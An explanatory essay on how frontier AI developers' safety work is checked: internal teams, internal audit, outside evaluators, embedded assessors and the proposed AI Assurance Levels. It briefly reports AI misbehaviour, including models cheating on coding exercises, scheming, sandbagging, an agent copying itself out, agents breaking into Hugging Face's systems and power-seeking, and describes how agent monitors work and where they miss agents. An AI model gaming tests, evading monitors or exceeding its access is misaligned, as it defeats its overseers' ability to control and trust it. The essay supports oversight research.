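# Internal safety work and third-party auditing at AI developers: total assurance and accountability

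## Who checks an AI developer's safety work

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, share the work of checking those models with a growing number of other organisations. A developer's own staff test a model during training and again before release. Developers also hire specialist firms to do parts of this work. Nonprofits, consultancies and government institutes in Britain and the United States run their own tests, and since March 2026 a few outsiders have worked inside developers' offices. The mix varies by company. Suppose one developer employs a handful of safety researchers and buys testing from half a dozen outside organisations, while another employs several hundred and gives almost no outsiders access. How much justified confidence does each provide that its systems are safe, and who is accountable if they are not?

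The number of people or organisations involved doesn't measure how thoroughly safety work is checked. The large team may spend nearly all its time building safeguards and very little testing whether they work. The six outside organisations may all be sending similar questions to the same model through the same interface.

### Safety work and assurance

Safety work here means anything people do to make a system safer, such as training it differently, adding safeguards, testing it, or monitoring it in use. Assurance means evidence and argument that give someone justified confidence in a safety claim. A developer can do a lot of safety work while providing very little assurance.

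One example of safety work is building a monitor, a program that reads what AI agents do and flags actions that look harmful. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers use them in their own research and operations, often before any public release, a practice called internal deployment. Engineers write the monitor, connect it to the company's systems and put colleagues on call to read the flags. When they finish, the company still doesn't know how much the monitor misses.

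To find out whether the monitor works, somebody has to confirm that it covers every agent whose actions matter, plant harmful actions and count how many it catches, and trace some of its flags to see whether a person looked at them in time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends that outsiders examine much the same things: coverage, reliability and what happens after a flag. The developer's own engineers could also do these checks. In either case, the assurance consists of the results and the reasoning that leads from them to a claim, such as that the monitor would catch an agent trying to copy itself out of the company.

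Testing falls under both headings, because fixing a bug that a test finds makes the system safer, and the record of the test is evidence. That evidence has to reach the person it is meant to assure. The engineer who ran the test may have good reason to trust the monitor, but a customer or an insurer may see only a sentence about it in the system card, the report that developers publish alongside a new model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that these cards often don't explain how outside evaluators did their tests, and sometimes don't name the evaluators.

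### The parties, and whom they work for

The most important facts about a checking party are who directs it, who pays it, what it is allowed to see and whom it reports to. The table shows the usual arrangement for each kind of party, but exceptions are common.

| Party | Who directs it | Who pays it | What it sees | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety teams | Management | Developer | Models, code, training data, incident records, colleagues | Management |
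| Internal audit and board | The board | Developer | Records and staff it asks for | The board; the board answers to owners |
| Contractor | Developer | Developer | What the task needs | The team that hired it |
| Outside evaluator | Itself, within an agreed scope | Developer, donors or its own funds | Anything from the public product to near-employee access | Developer and, within agreed limits, the public |
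| Auditor | Itself, against a stated standard | Usually the company under audit | Non-public systems, records and staff | The company's board, the public in summary, sometimes a regulator |
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | What developers agree to share | Government and the developer, sometimes the public |

A developer's own safety teams are closest to the evidence. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) makes this point, calling self-assessment the usual starting point for any independent evaluation. It adds that the effect of internal findings depends on how they are communicated within the company and how much management cares about them. The reporting line is weak here because the managers who receive the findings are also trying to ship the product.

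Internal audit partly avoids this problem. Internal auditors are employees who check whether other employees follow the company's procedures, and in most large companies they report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. The board can overrule or dismiss those managers, but it depends heavily on what staff tell it. Equivalent bodies at AI developers include OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to take serious or unresolved concerns to such bodies.

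A contractor is an outside firm that does safety work the developer orders and directs, though it may not be called a contractor. In November 2026 OpenAI named four "embedded assessors". One of them, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI says its own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's assessments, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work, and he is right about the reporting line. The work may be excellent and make OpenAI's models safer, but an outsider should count it as help to the safety team rather than as a check on it.

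Outside evaluators are separate organisations that test models or safeguards and reach their own conclusions. The best known include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research, which look for models that might act against their developers' intentions, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risk. Their funding varies. METR takes no money from AI companies. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, but some decline, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

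Access varies just as much, even at a single company. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Evaluators on the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Those on the top tier, so far only METR, have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff.

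Unlike an evaluator, an auditor works against a standard that others can read. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a model or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming whether a particular claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination that gives assurance that a company's information is accurate, or that it meets the applicable standards. For frontier AI, they also require deep access to non-public information. They wrote that, by this definition, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025. However, they counted one METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples of the lowest of their AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale of the confidence an audit can give. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

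Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do not depend on developers for funding, but they do depend on them for access, which developers have granted voluntarily. Their pre-release tests have found problems that developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues still doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the auditing, and propose that they set standards and supervise private auditors.

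### Independence

Independence is freedom from the developer's influence over the scope, method, staffing, pay, conclusions and publication of the work. In practice, an organisation can be independent in some of these respects and not in others, though people use the word as if it were all or nothing.

METR is about as financially independent as an evaluator can be. Still, in a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), it said that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to keep relations cordial. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, evaluators use their own methods and no payment depends on the result, but they need OpenAI's written approval before publishing what they write. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

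Published criteria for evaluator independence tend to start with financial ties. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess. In September, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter that also ruled out other significant business between the two and payment that depends on the findings. An evaluator could meet all of these conditions and still have no say over which model it tests or for how long.

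### Accountability

The account of accountability that best fits this subject is the one Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, published in 2007. He describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. For AI, the actor is usually the developer, and the forum might be a board, a regulator, a court or a parliamentary committee.

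A published test result provides only some of this. In November 2026 METR published an analysis, covered in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), in which it concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data and let it interview staff. After publication Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, replied at length. He agreed with many of the conclusions, defended the company's heavy redactions and conceded that they make METR's work harder for others to check. The public therefore got a finding and an explanation, but McCandlish gave the explanation voluntarily. No reader could have required a fuller answer, and if the answer had been poor, nobody involved, including METR, had the power to do anything about it.

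For comparison, California sued OpenAI in the same month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general alleges some 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Whatever the merits of the case, a court is a forum in the full sense because it can demand documents, hear both sides, decide and impose a remedy.

Bad publicity is a consequence too, and customers or investors who read a worrying report may act on it. But they have no duty to ask questions, and they rarely know which ones to ask. Bovens did not think transparency was enough, because openness does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise what is disclosed. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) claims that embedded evaluators leave the company's accountability undiminished and make it easier to verify. This is fair up to a point,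 since evaluators can give a forum much better material to work with, provided that a forum exists.

### How the mix changed

For most of frontier AI's short history, developers' own staff did nearly all the checking. OpenAI began supporting independent evaluations of early model versions with GPT-4, launched in 2023. A year later, NTIA still judged internal evaluations more mature and robust than independent ones. Outside tests were typically brief. Evaluators received a nearly finished model through an interface that let them send questions and read replies. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they often got this access shortly before the model's public release.

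Outside testers then gradually gained more access. For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI gave some testers versions with fewer safeguards and let several organisations read the model's written reasoning, which might show signs of deliberate underperformance. In the same year, outsiders began to review developers' methods and arguments as well as their models. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI needed to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it by further training. Few organisations outside the large developers could run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and asked outsiders to criticise the design. It changed its procedure in response and gave reasons for the suggestions it rejected. In October 2025, METR published a summary of its part in that work and a review of an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's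 work.

Even so, Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators still had no more access than an ordinary user. Evaluators assessed models at a single point in time, under confidential contracts, and seldom assessed the organisation behind the model.

In 2026, outside checks widened to cover the developers themselves. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The exercise examined agents working inside the companies and was not tied to a product launch. By May, METR (2026) had also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from models that automate its research. Embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to its systems, staff and documents, began in March, when one METR researcher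 spent three weeks at Anthropic. A second embedded assessment followed at OpenAI in the summer, after that company's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then committed his company to permanent embedded evaluators on September 12, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed. Anthropic signed up Accenture within a week and began giving METR employee-like access in October. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce is staying for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;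 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers complained that this fell well short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Some outside evaluators still get only a short test through an interface. Before OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, SecureBio agreed to a test period of five business days but got four, NPR reports. Under the evaluators' own voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

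### Three views, and where they part

People hold roughly three positions on how to divide safety checks between a developer's own staff and outsiders. Some would rely mainly on the staff, who know the systems best, can act on a problem the same day and will have to fix it anyway. Others require independent outsiders because they think a company with a product to sell should not judge its own safety. A third group would ask who has checked each safety claim and how well, and then judge the total assurance, meaning the confidence that all the checks together justify after allowing for overlap, gaps and shared weaknesses. This group does not think the share of internal or external checking matters in itself.

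Four disagreements divide them, and evidence bears on each.

1. Whether more checkers mean more assurance. Five organisations that use the same method on the same model may add little to the first.
2. Whether outsiders find what insiders miss, given the time and access they actually get.
3. Whether an evaluator can produce evidence that others should trust when the developer chooses it, pays it or edits its report.
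4. Who answers when the work is divided. A developer can point to its evaluators, and the evaluators can point to a scope that the developer set.

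## The case for relying mainly on the developer's own staff

The people who build a model usually learn about its problems first. If a model starts cheating on its coding exercises halfway through training, staff can spot this in the logs the same afternoon. They can then compare the model with the version saved the day before, look through the data it was trained on in between, and stop the run. An outside evaluator who receives the finished model some weeks later may never learn of the cheating.

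Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), nearly all of whom worked at Google, made an early version of this argument in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They wrote that outside auditors could query a system but could not see its training data or intermediate versions, which companies protect as trade secrets. Outside audits also tended to come after release, when the system had already harmed people. An internal team can work during development, and its findings can persuade a company to drop a product before anyone uses it. Some outsiders have since gained much more access than Raji and colleagues expected, but this is still rare.

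Insiders can also keep up with new releases more easily. Frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). Outside evaluators often need 20 business days, which is about a quarter of that interval. They can also only report the faults they find, whereas staff can retrain the model, rewrite the safeguard or delay the launch, and will still be there six months later to see whether the fix worked.

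Secrecy is another reason to keep the work in-house. Checking some safety claims means handling model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), versions with the safeguards switched off, or details of how a safeguard detects misuse. Each additional organisation that holds this material is another place it could be stolen from. Gomez and colleagues point out that in-house auditors work within the company's existing security, while handing the whole job to an outside firm requires the most sharing, which may be impractical for developers whose models could do extreme damage if misused. This argument is much weaker when outsiders work on the developer's premises and machines.

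Staff may also be franker when they write only for colleagues. BSA, a software trade association, told NTIA, the US agency, that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish their self-assessments. BSA's members would benefit from avoiding that requirement, but the effect is plausible. It is a reason to keep some findings from the public, but outside auditors could still read them in confidence.

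### What developers want outsiders for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, sets out the developers' view of outside checking in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The paper describes a process in which internal teams first test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, if it does, whether the safeguards are good enough. It says outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" this work.

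Confirmation means checking work the developer has already done. If a developer reports that a model falls just short of its threshold for dangerous ability at autonomous AI research, an outside party could rerun the same tests with the same prompts and scoring. The Forum says that such replication often turns up errors in how the developer ran the test, or scores that shift when someone slightly rewords a question. A reviewer can also confirm or dispute a result without running any tests, for instance by asking whether a test about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology.

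When the purpose is robustness, the outsider chooses the method. METR uses its own set of tasks to measure how well a model can do AI research alone, and Apollo Research has its own techniques for detecting scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended aims. This work also includes attacking the safeguards. For example, a chemist might ask about a dangerous compound in an unusual notation to see whether a filter that blocks its common name still recognises it. The Forum says a developer's own staff could do some of this work if they are sufficiently independent of the teams they are testing.

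Supplementation fills gaps in the developer's expertise. An experienced penetration tester, someone who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission, might judge whether a model's hacking skills would help in a real attack and design tests for the developer to use. The Forum acknowledges that this adds capacity more than it evaluates safety claims, which makes it contractor's work.

The Forum has practical reasons for keeping outsiders in a supporting role. Few organisations can do this testing, few people know both AI and a field such as biosecurity, and the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. But under its account, the developer also decides when outsiders come in, how much they see and which purpose they serve. The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. That judgement rests on the developer's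 own tests, so if they wrongly place a model far from the threshold, the model may also receive less of the outside scrutiny that might have caught the mistake.

### How mature internal checks are

The best-known official support for relying on insiders comes from NTIA, which judged on March 27, 2024, that internal evaluations were then more mature and robust than independent ones and therefore suited many AI companies. NTIA was summarising public comments and had not compared the results of the two kinds of evaluation. The comments it cites on this point came from the software company Workday and four business associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce.

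In the same passage, NTIA said that self-assessment was unlikely to suffice, because independent evaluation had proved necessary in other fields and companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. The engineering body IEEE had told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software was a clear conflict of interest. NTIA also cited a condition that the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, attached to internal testing. If a company cannot safely give outsiders enough access, it should say publicly which dangerous capabilities it tests for, how, and what it would do if it found one.

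Since then, outsiders have gained the access described in the previous section, and developers have written down more of what they expect of themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting a frontier safety framework, a policy that links a model's capabilities to the protections it needs. These frameworks shaped laws in California, New York and the European Union. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that the company manages systemic risk adequately. The code does not specify whether that person must be an employee.

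NTIA's comparison describes early 2024, and even then insiders were ahead mainly in testing models. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about developers' governance and organisational controls, or about whether companies were following their own frameworks.

### Building independence inside the company

Banks and other large companies have long tried to give some employees enough independence to check the rest. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, promotes the usual design, the three lines model. It was called the "three lines of defense" until the IIA revised it in July 2020 (IIA, 2020).

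The model divides people by role. At an AI developer, the engineers who build and run the agent monitor from the previous section would be the operating teams and would remain responsible for the risks of what they build. A risk function would set requirements for the monitor, such as the share of harmful actions it must catch, and challenge the engineers' evidence that it meets them. Internal audit would check whether the engineers and the risk staff were doing their jobs and report its findings to the board.

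Only internal audit is independent of management in this design. The IIA says that risk staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice feeds into management's decisions. Internal auditors make no management decisions. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit, meets with them without managers present, and approves the audit plan and its budget. Auditors can consult any person or record they need, and they do not give assurance about anything they recently ran themselves.

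Most teams that AI developers call safety teams would fail this test. A team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then measures how often it refuses is an operating team. A separate group that tests the model before release is closer to a risk function. Both can do excellent work, but the board still needs someone else to tell it how far to trust their reports.

There is little evidence that the three lines model works. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how AI companies could adopt it but found no good studies of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinationals in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. The survey was small and measured only perceptions. Critics add that risk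 staff may lack the expertise to challenge the operating teams and may not realise that they see only what those teams choose to show them. Schuett still thinks the model can work, depending largely on how a company applies it.

### Two kinds of internal audit

"Internal audit" can mean any audit by a company's own staff or the permanent function that reports to the board. Raji and colleagues designed an audit of the first kind. It examines a single product before launch, and they illustrate it with an invented company that wants its photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles.

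1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for, which of the company's principles apply and whom it could harm.
2. **Mapping.** They interview the people building it and list the ways it could fail. Autistic customers, or customers from cultures with different habits of smiling, might not set off the camera.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the records of the model and its data. These show that about 78% of the faces in the training set belong to people aged 45 or younger.
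4. **Testing.** They try inputs likely to break the system and find that it works less well for some under-represented groups.
5. **Reflection.** Auditors and engineers agree on remedies, such as more varied training data and a camera trigger that customers have to switch on.

In a second invented case, about a tool that screens families for child abuse, the same process might lead the company to cancel the project. Because both cases are hypothetical, they show how an audit would run but are not evidence of whether managers would accept an unwelcome result. A professional auditor would also worry that Raji and colleagues allow auditors to write missing records, because auditors who then rely on those records are partly checking their own work.

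*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues for a permanent team of internal auditors, who would mainly examine the company's risk management. They would ask how the company decided which capabilities to test for. They would sit in when researchers discuss worrying results, because the people who develop a model often run the tests during training and may play down what they find, consciously or not. They would also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework or treats it as a formality.

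They could also hire outside hackers to test the company's security. Schuett cites a finding by RAND, a US research organisation, that frontier developers could not defend themselves against the most advanced attackers. This weakens the argument that keeping checks in-house protects secrets, since attackers may be able to steal secrets that only the developer holds.

Schuett is mainly concerned with what information reaches the board. Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how much to trust that assessment. OpenAI's directors reportedly felt that Sam Altman had withheld information from them before they dismissed him in 2023. Schuett treats this as a warning, though he doubts anyone can say what an internal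 auditor would have changed.

Gomez and colleagues favour putting such a function under a head of audit on the company's staff, who brings in outside specialists as needed. The most sensitive material can then stay with employees, or with the head of audit alone. They also warn against auditing only committees and procedures, which costs little and disturbs few people. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known software flaws that it had left unpatched. An AI developer could similarly have exemplary committees and a monitor that misses most of what it should catch.

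Timing is a harder problem. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, and a developer with a major release every 110 days would put out three models between audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. These reviews give the board less certainty than a full audit, but they deliver findings while the board can still act on them.

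### What developers have in place

Schuett found no public evidence of an internal audit function at the frontier developers, though Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, appears to have a company-wide one. Developers have relied more on officers, internal committees and special powers for their boards. OpenAI's 2023 safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, announced a cross-company Safety Advisory Group and let the board overrule senior management. Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council, but Schuett thought its main job was to uphold the company's AI principles.

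At Anthropic, for example, a body outside management can request an external review of the risk reports that management's staff write. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that the company will publish its Risk Reports with some redactions and aims to have credible outside parties review them. Under rules in effect since April 29, 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, can request such a review and must approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

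An earlier version of Anthropic's policy also committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer and giving staff a way to report breaches to that officer anonymously. The IIA would probably class such an officer as part of the risk function. The trustees are further removed, but like most part-time overseers they depend on briefings, whereas internal auditors could investigate for themselves.

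### The same managers

However capable the staff are, the same managers decide the release date, the testing budget and how much evidence is enough. If a test for biological risk gives a borderline result four days before a launch and the team asks for two more weeks, management can refuse, agree but move half the team to another project, or decide that the result already meets the standard that management itself wrote. Even if everyone involved is honest, they could be too ready to believe that the model is safe.

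Schuett sees this problem in the safety frameworks he examined, which committed developers to pause if their safety measures proved inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people assessing the measures had strong reasons to find them adequate. Internal audit helps, but senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors too. Although he is a leading advocate of internal audit for AI developers, Schuett also wants outside auditors and, eventually, regulation, because he doesn't think developers should judge their own work.

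Defenders of the insider view reply that managers have reason not to cut corners, because doing so puts their company's reputation at risk. After Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, Alphabet's shares fell 9%, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. But anyone could check those mistakes. A weak safety test on an unreleased model may never become public, and a company can protect its reputation by looking careful. Schuett concedes that internal audit itself could become a way of looking careful.

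Lawsuits can uncover more, and California's case against OpenAI shows that developers do face them. But that case concerns incidents that have already happened, and after a large enough disaster no company could pay for the damage. Liability can also make people less willing to look for problems. Schuett notes that executives who are personally liable for mistakes may resist an audit that could reveal flaws in their work. Staff may also avoid writing frank internal memos, because a plaintiff's lawyer would ask for them.

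Whistleblowers can act before any harm is done. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Internal audit could take the complaint to the board without spreading dangerous technical details outside the company. If only four people know about the problem, this would work better than an anonymous form, because managers could easily guess who sent the form. The engineer would also need protection from dismissal. Even with good protection, people can report only what they have noticed, so nobody would report a flawed monitor if the whole team wrongly believed that it caught nearly everything.

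## The case for independent outside verification

Customers can't tell from what a developer publishes whether its agent monitor works. The evidence that would settle the question includes the monitor's code, the list of agents it should cover and the harmful actions it missed in tests. Publishing this would help people get past the monitor, so the developer has a good reason to publish only a summary. The developer also benefits when readers interpret that summary generously, because it sells access to the models it monitors.

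When the only people who have seen the evidence also profit from a favourable reading of it, someone without that interest has to examine it and tell everyone else what they found. The problem would be manageable if anyone could check the evidence, or if the people who held it had no stake in what it showed.

Making developers publish more helps only up to a point. Brundage and colleagues, who make this argument at length, expect more of the important evidence to become secret over time. Developers may keep some of their most dangerous models for internal use, where the public can't test them. They already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make a weapon, because publishing those details would help people do it.

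Internal auditors can see the secret evidence, but Brundage and colleagues consider them too close to the company to give the public credible assurance. They point to the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator inside the company, but in internal surveys 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. The crashes suggest that a formal duty to the public gives employees limited protection when managers want to release a product, but they don't prove that self-certification always fails, since commercial aviation has an exceptional safety record overall.

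Outsiders can also compare companies. If two developers say they monitor their agents carefully, but only one has spent the money to do it, customers can't tell which one it is, and the careless company has lower costs. An auditor who has seen both monitors can identify the careful company, and can pass good methods from one company to the other.

An audit still requires trust, however, because readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on the auditor's judgment instead of the developer's. When METR read the unredacted version of an Anthropic safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable, readers gained a second opinion on passages they couldn't read. That opinion is useful only if the auditor has less at stake than the developer and somebody can check the auditor's work.

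### What an audit would cover

In frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, auditors use access to confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. These standards can come from the law, industry practice or the company's own policies. Auditors need to do both because a company that claims very little would easily pass a check of its claims. For example, a developer that says only that it thought about safety before a launch could make that true by holding one meeting.

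The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would leave out wider changes that no single company causes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

Some of the 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more work if developers adopted the proposal. Miles Brundage, the lead author and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote this kind of auditing. He told Fortune that AVERI is a think tank and isn't trying to sign up large companies as customers (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to scrutinize its optimistic parts, particularly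 the estimates of cost and readiness.

### Why audit the company as well as the model

An auditor who assesses a model correctly can still be wrong about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, a conclusion about the whole drawn from one part. They describe four ways it can happen.

An auditor might examine the public chatbot while a research version with fewer safeguards runs inside the company. Engineers might also give the audited product a new tool or loosen a filter a week later, so that the finding no longer describes what customers use, even though the model is the same. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single conversation may still carry it out when a program divides the work into innocent-looking steps. Even if a company guards its public interface well, thieves could copy the model's weights from poorly guarded training computers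 and run it without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

To avoid these mistakes, auditors would examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance. If nobody can explain what some chips are being used for, they may be training or running a model the auditor doesn't know about. Examining governance helps the auditor judge how far to trust everything else. For example, a report on the agent monitor is more credible if its writer could safely have rated the monitor poorly.

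Internal deployment is the clearest reason to audit more than released products. A coding agent inside an AI company may have permission to change training code or start large computing jobs, which no customer's chatbot could do. A test before public release would come after the agent is already in use, or would never happen if the company doesn't release the model that runs it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to ask which models the company uses internally, with what permissions and under what rules. They would treat missing or sparse rules on internal use as a sign that the safeguards may have gaps too.

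### Four levels of confidence

No audit can check everything, so Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state how much readers can rely on it. Their AI Assurance Levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to accept from the developer without checking.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could conclude | If the developer lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some with filters off; selected documents; written statements; a few interviews | Found no glaring problem in this system | The lie probably survives, because the auditor takes most statements at face value |
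| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Partial view of the model's workings; samples of logs; computing records; incident and decision records; interviews across the company | Repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Cherry-picked results may come to light, but a long-running concealment or a hidden system may not |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, training data and staff; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Found no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Most lies fail, unless the developer tampers with the monitoring or several parties collude |
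| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Confirmed that the company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | The lie fails unless it uses a method that the designers of the checks did not foresee |

One difference between AAL-2 and AAL-3 is that auditors at the two lower levels look mainly for mistakes and carelessness, while auditors at the two higher levels also look for fraud. Fraud is much harder to find because a dishonest developer chooses what to hide. Financial auditors still have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud after more than a century of practice.

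Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. That second group might include, for example, any company that had, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the best available. They judged AAL-1 achievable in January 2026 and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and called both dates uncertain. For now, they want the leading companies to run trials of AAL-3 and AAL-4.

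The recommended minimum, AAL-1, is in tension with their case for auditing whole companies. They acknowledge that an AAL-1 audit provides little information about internal deployment or any system other than the one examined. A developer could meet it with a sound report on its public chatbot while running its most powerful agents elsewhere in the company. AAL-1 is a reasonable starting point because such audits are already feasible, but anyone worried mainly about what happens inside developers would need at least AAL-2.

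### Checking one claim

A developer might claim that its monitoring covers all internal agents, which is more specific than most developers' public claims. It is hard to check that no agents are left out.

At AAL-1, the auditor would read the monitoring policy, interview the engineer in charge and get a signed statement that the claim is true. The developer might also supply a list of its agents and show that each one appears in the monitor's records. After three weeks, the auditor could fairly report finding nothing that contradicted the claim. But if a research team had started its own agents without registering them, they would be missing from both the developer's list and the monitor's records, and the two would still match.

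At AAL-2, the auditor could instead start from the computing records, which show which jobs ran on the company's machines, whether or not anyone registered them as agents. The auditor would pick jobs at random, work out which were agents and look for those in the monitor's logs. Interviews would also help by revealing things that no policy document would. For example, a researcher might mention that her team switches the monitor off for long experiments because it slows them down.

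Random sampling can show fairly precisely how much a monitor might have missed. If the monitor missed 1% of agent jobs, the chance of picking 300 at random and finding all of them in its logs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who found all 300 could therefore be roughly 95% confident that the monitor missed less than 1%. That is far better evidence than a signed statement, but it doesn't prove that the monitor recorded every job. At a company that runs a million agent jobs a month, the monitor could still miss almost 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the computing records are complete, so it would not reveal whether a developer had removed jobs it wanted to hide before handing the records over.

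At AAL-3, the auditor would monitor the company continuously and compare its declared work with the total capacity of its machines. The company would have to explain any large gap. This method is better at finding a secret training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks, than a handful of unmonitored agents, which may use very little computing power. The auditor would also need the logs of the servers that run the models, and the authority to investigate anything odd in them.

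An AAL-4 auditor would assume that the developer might forge those logs. Records that reveal tampering, checks built into the chips and surprise visits would make forgery difficult, and employees could earn a reward for reporting computers that the company had not disclosed. Few customers need this much certainty about an agent monitor. Brundage and colleagues have in mind cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

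Even a perfect result at AAL-4 would leave open how many harmful actions the monitor catches.

### Public inspectors instead of private auditors

So far, audits have depended on the developer agreeing to them, signing a contract and opening its records. At AAL-3 the auditor needs authority to examine anything, but if that authority comes from a contract, the developer may be able to end the contract just when the auditor gets close to something embarrassing. Some people therefore want public inspectors, whose authority comes from the law.

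Inspectors of this kind already work full-time at nuclear plants and large banks in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power site. Its rules require the plant to give them office space and the same unfettered access as regular employees, and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC can fine the operator or order it to shut down a reactor.

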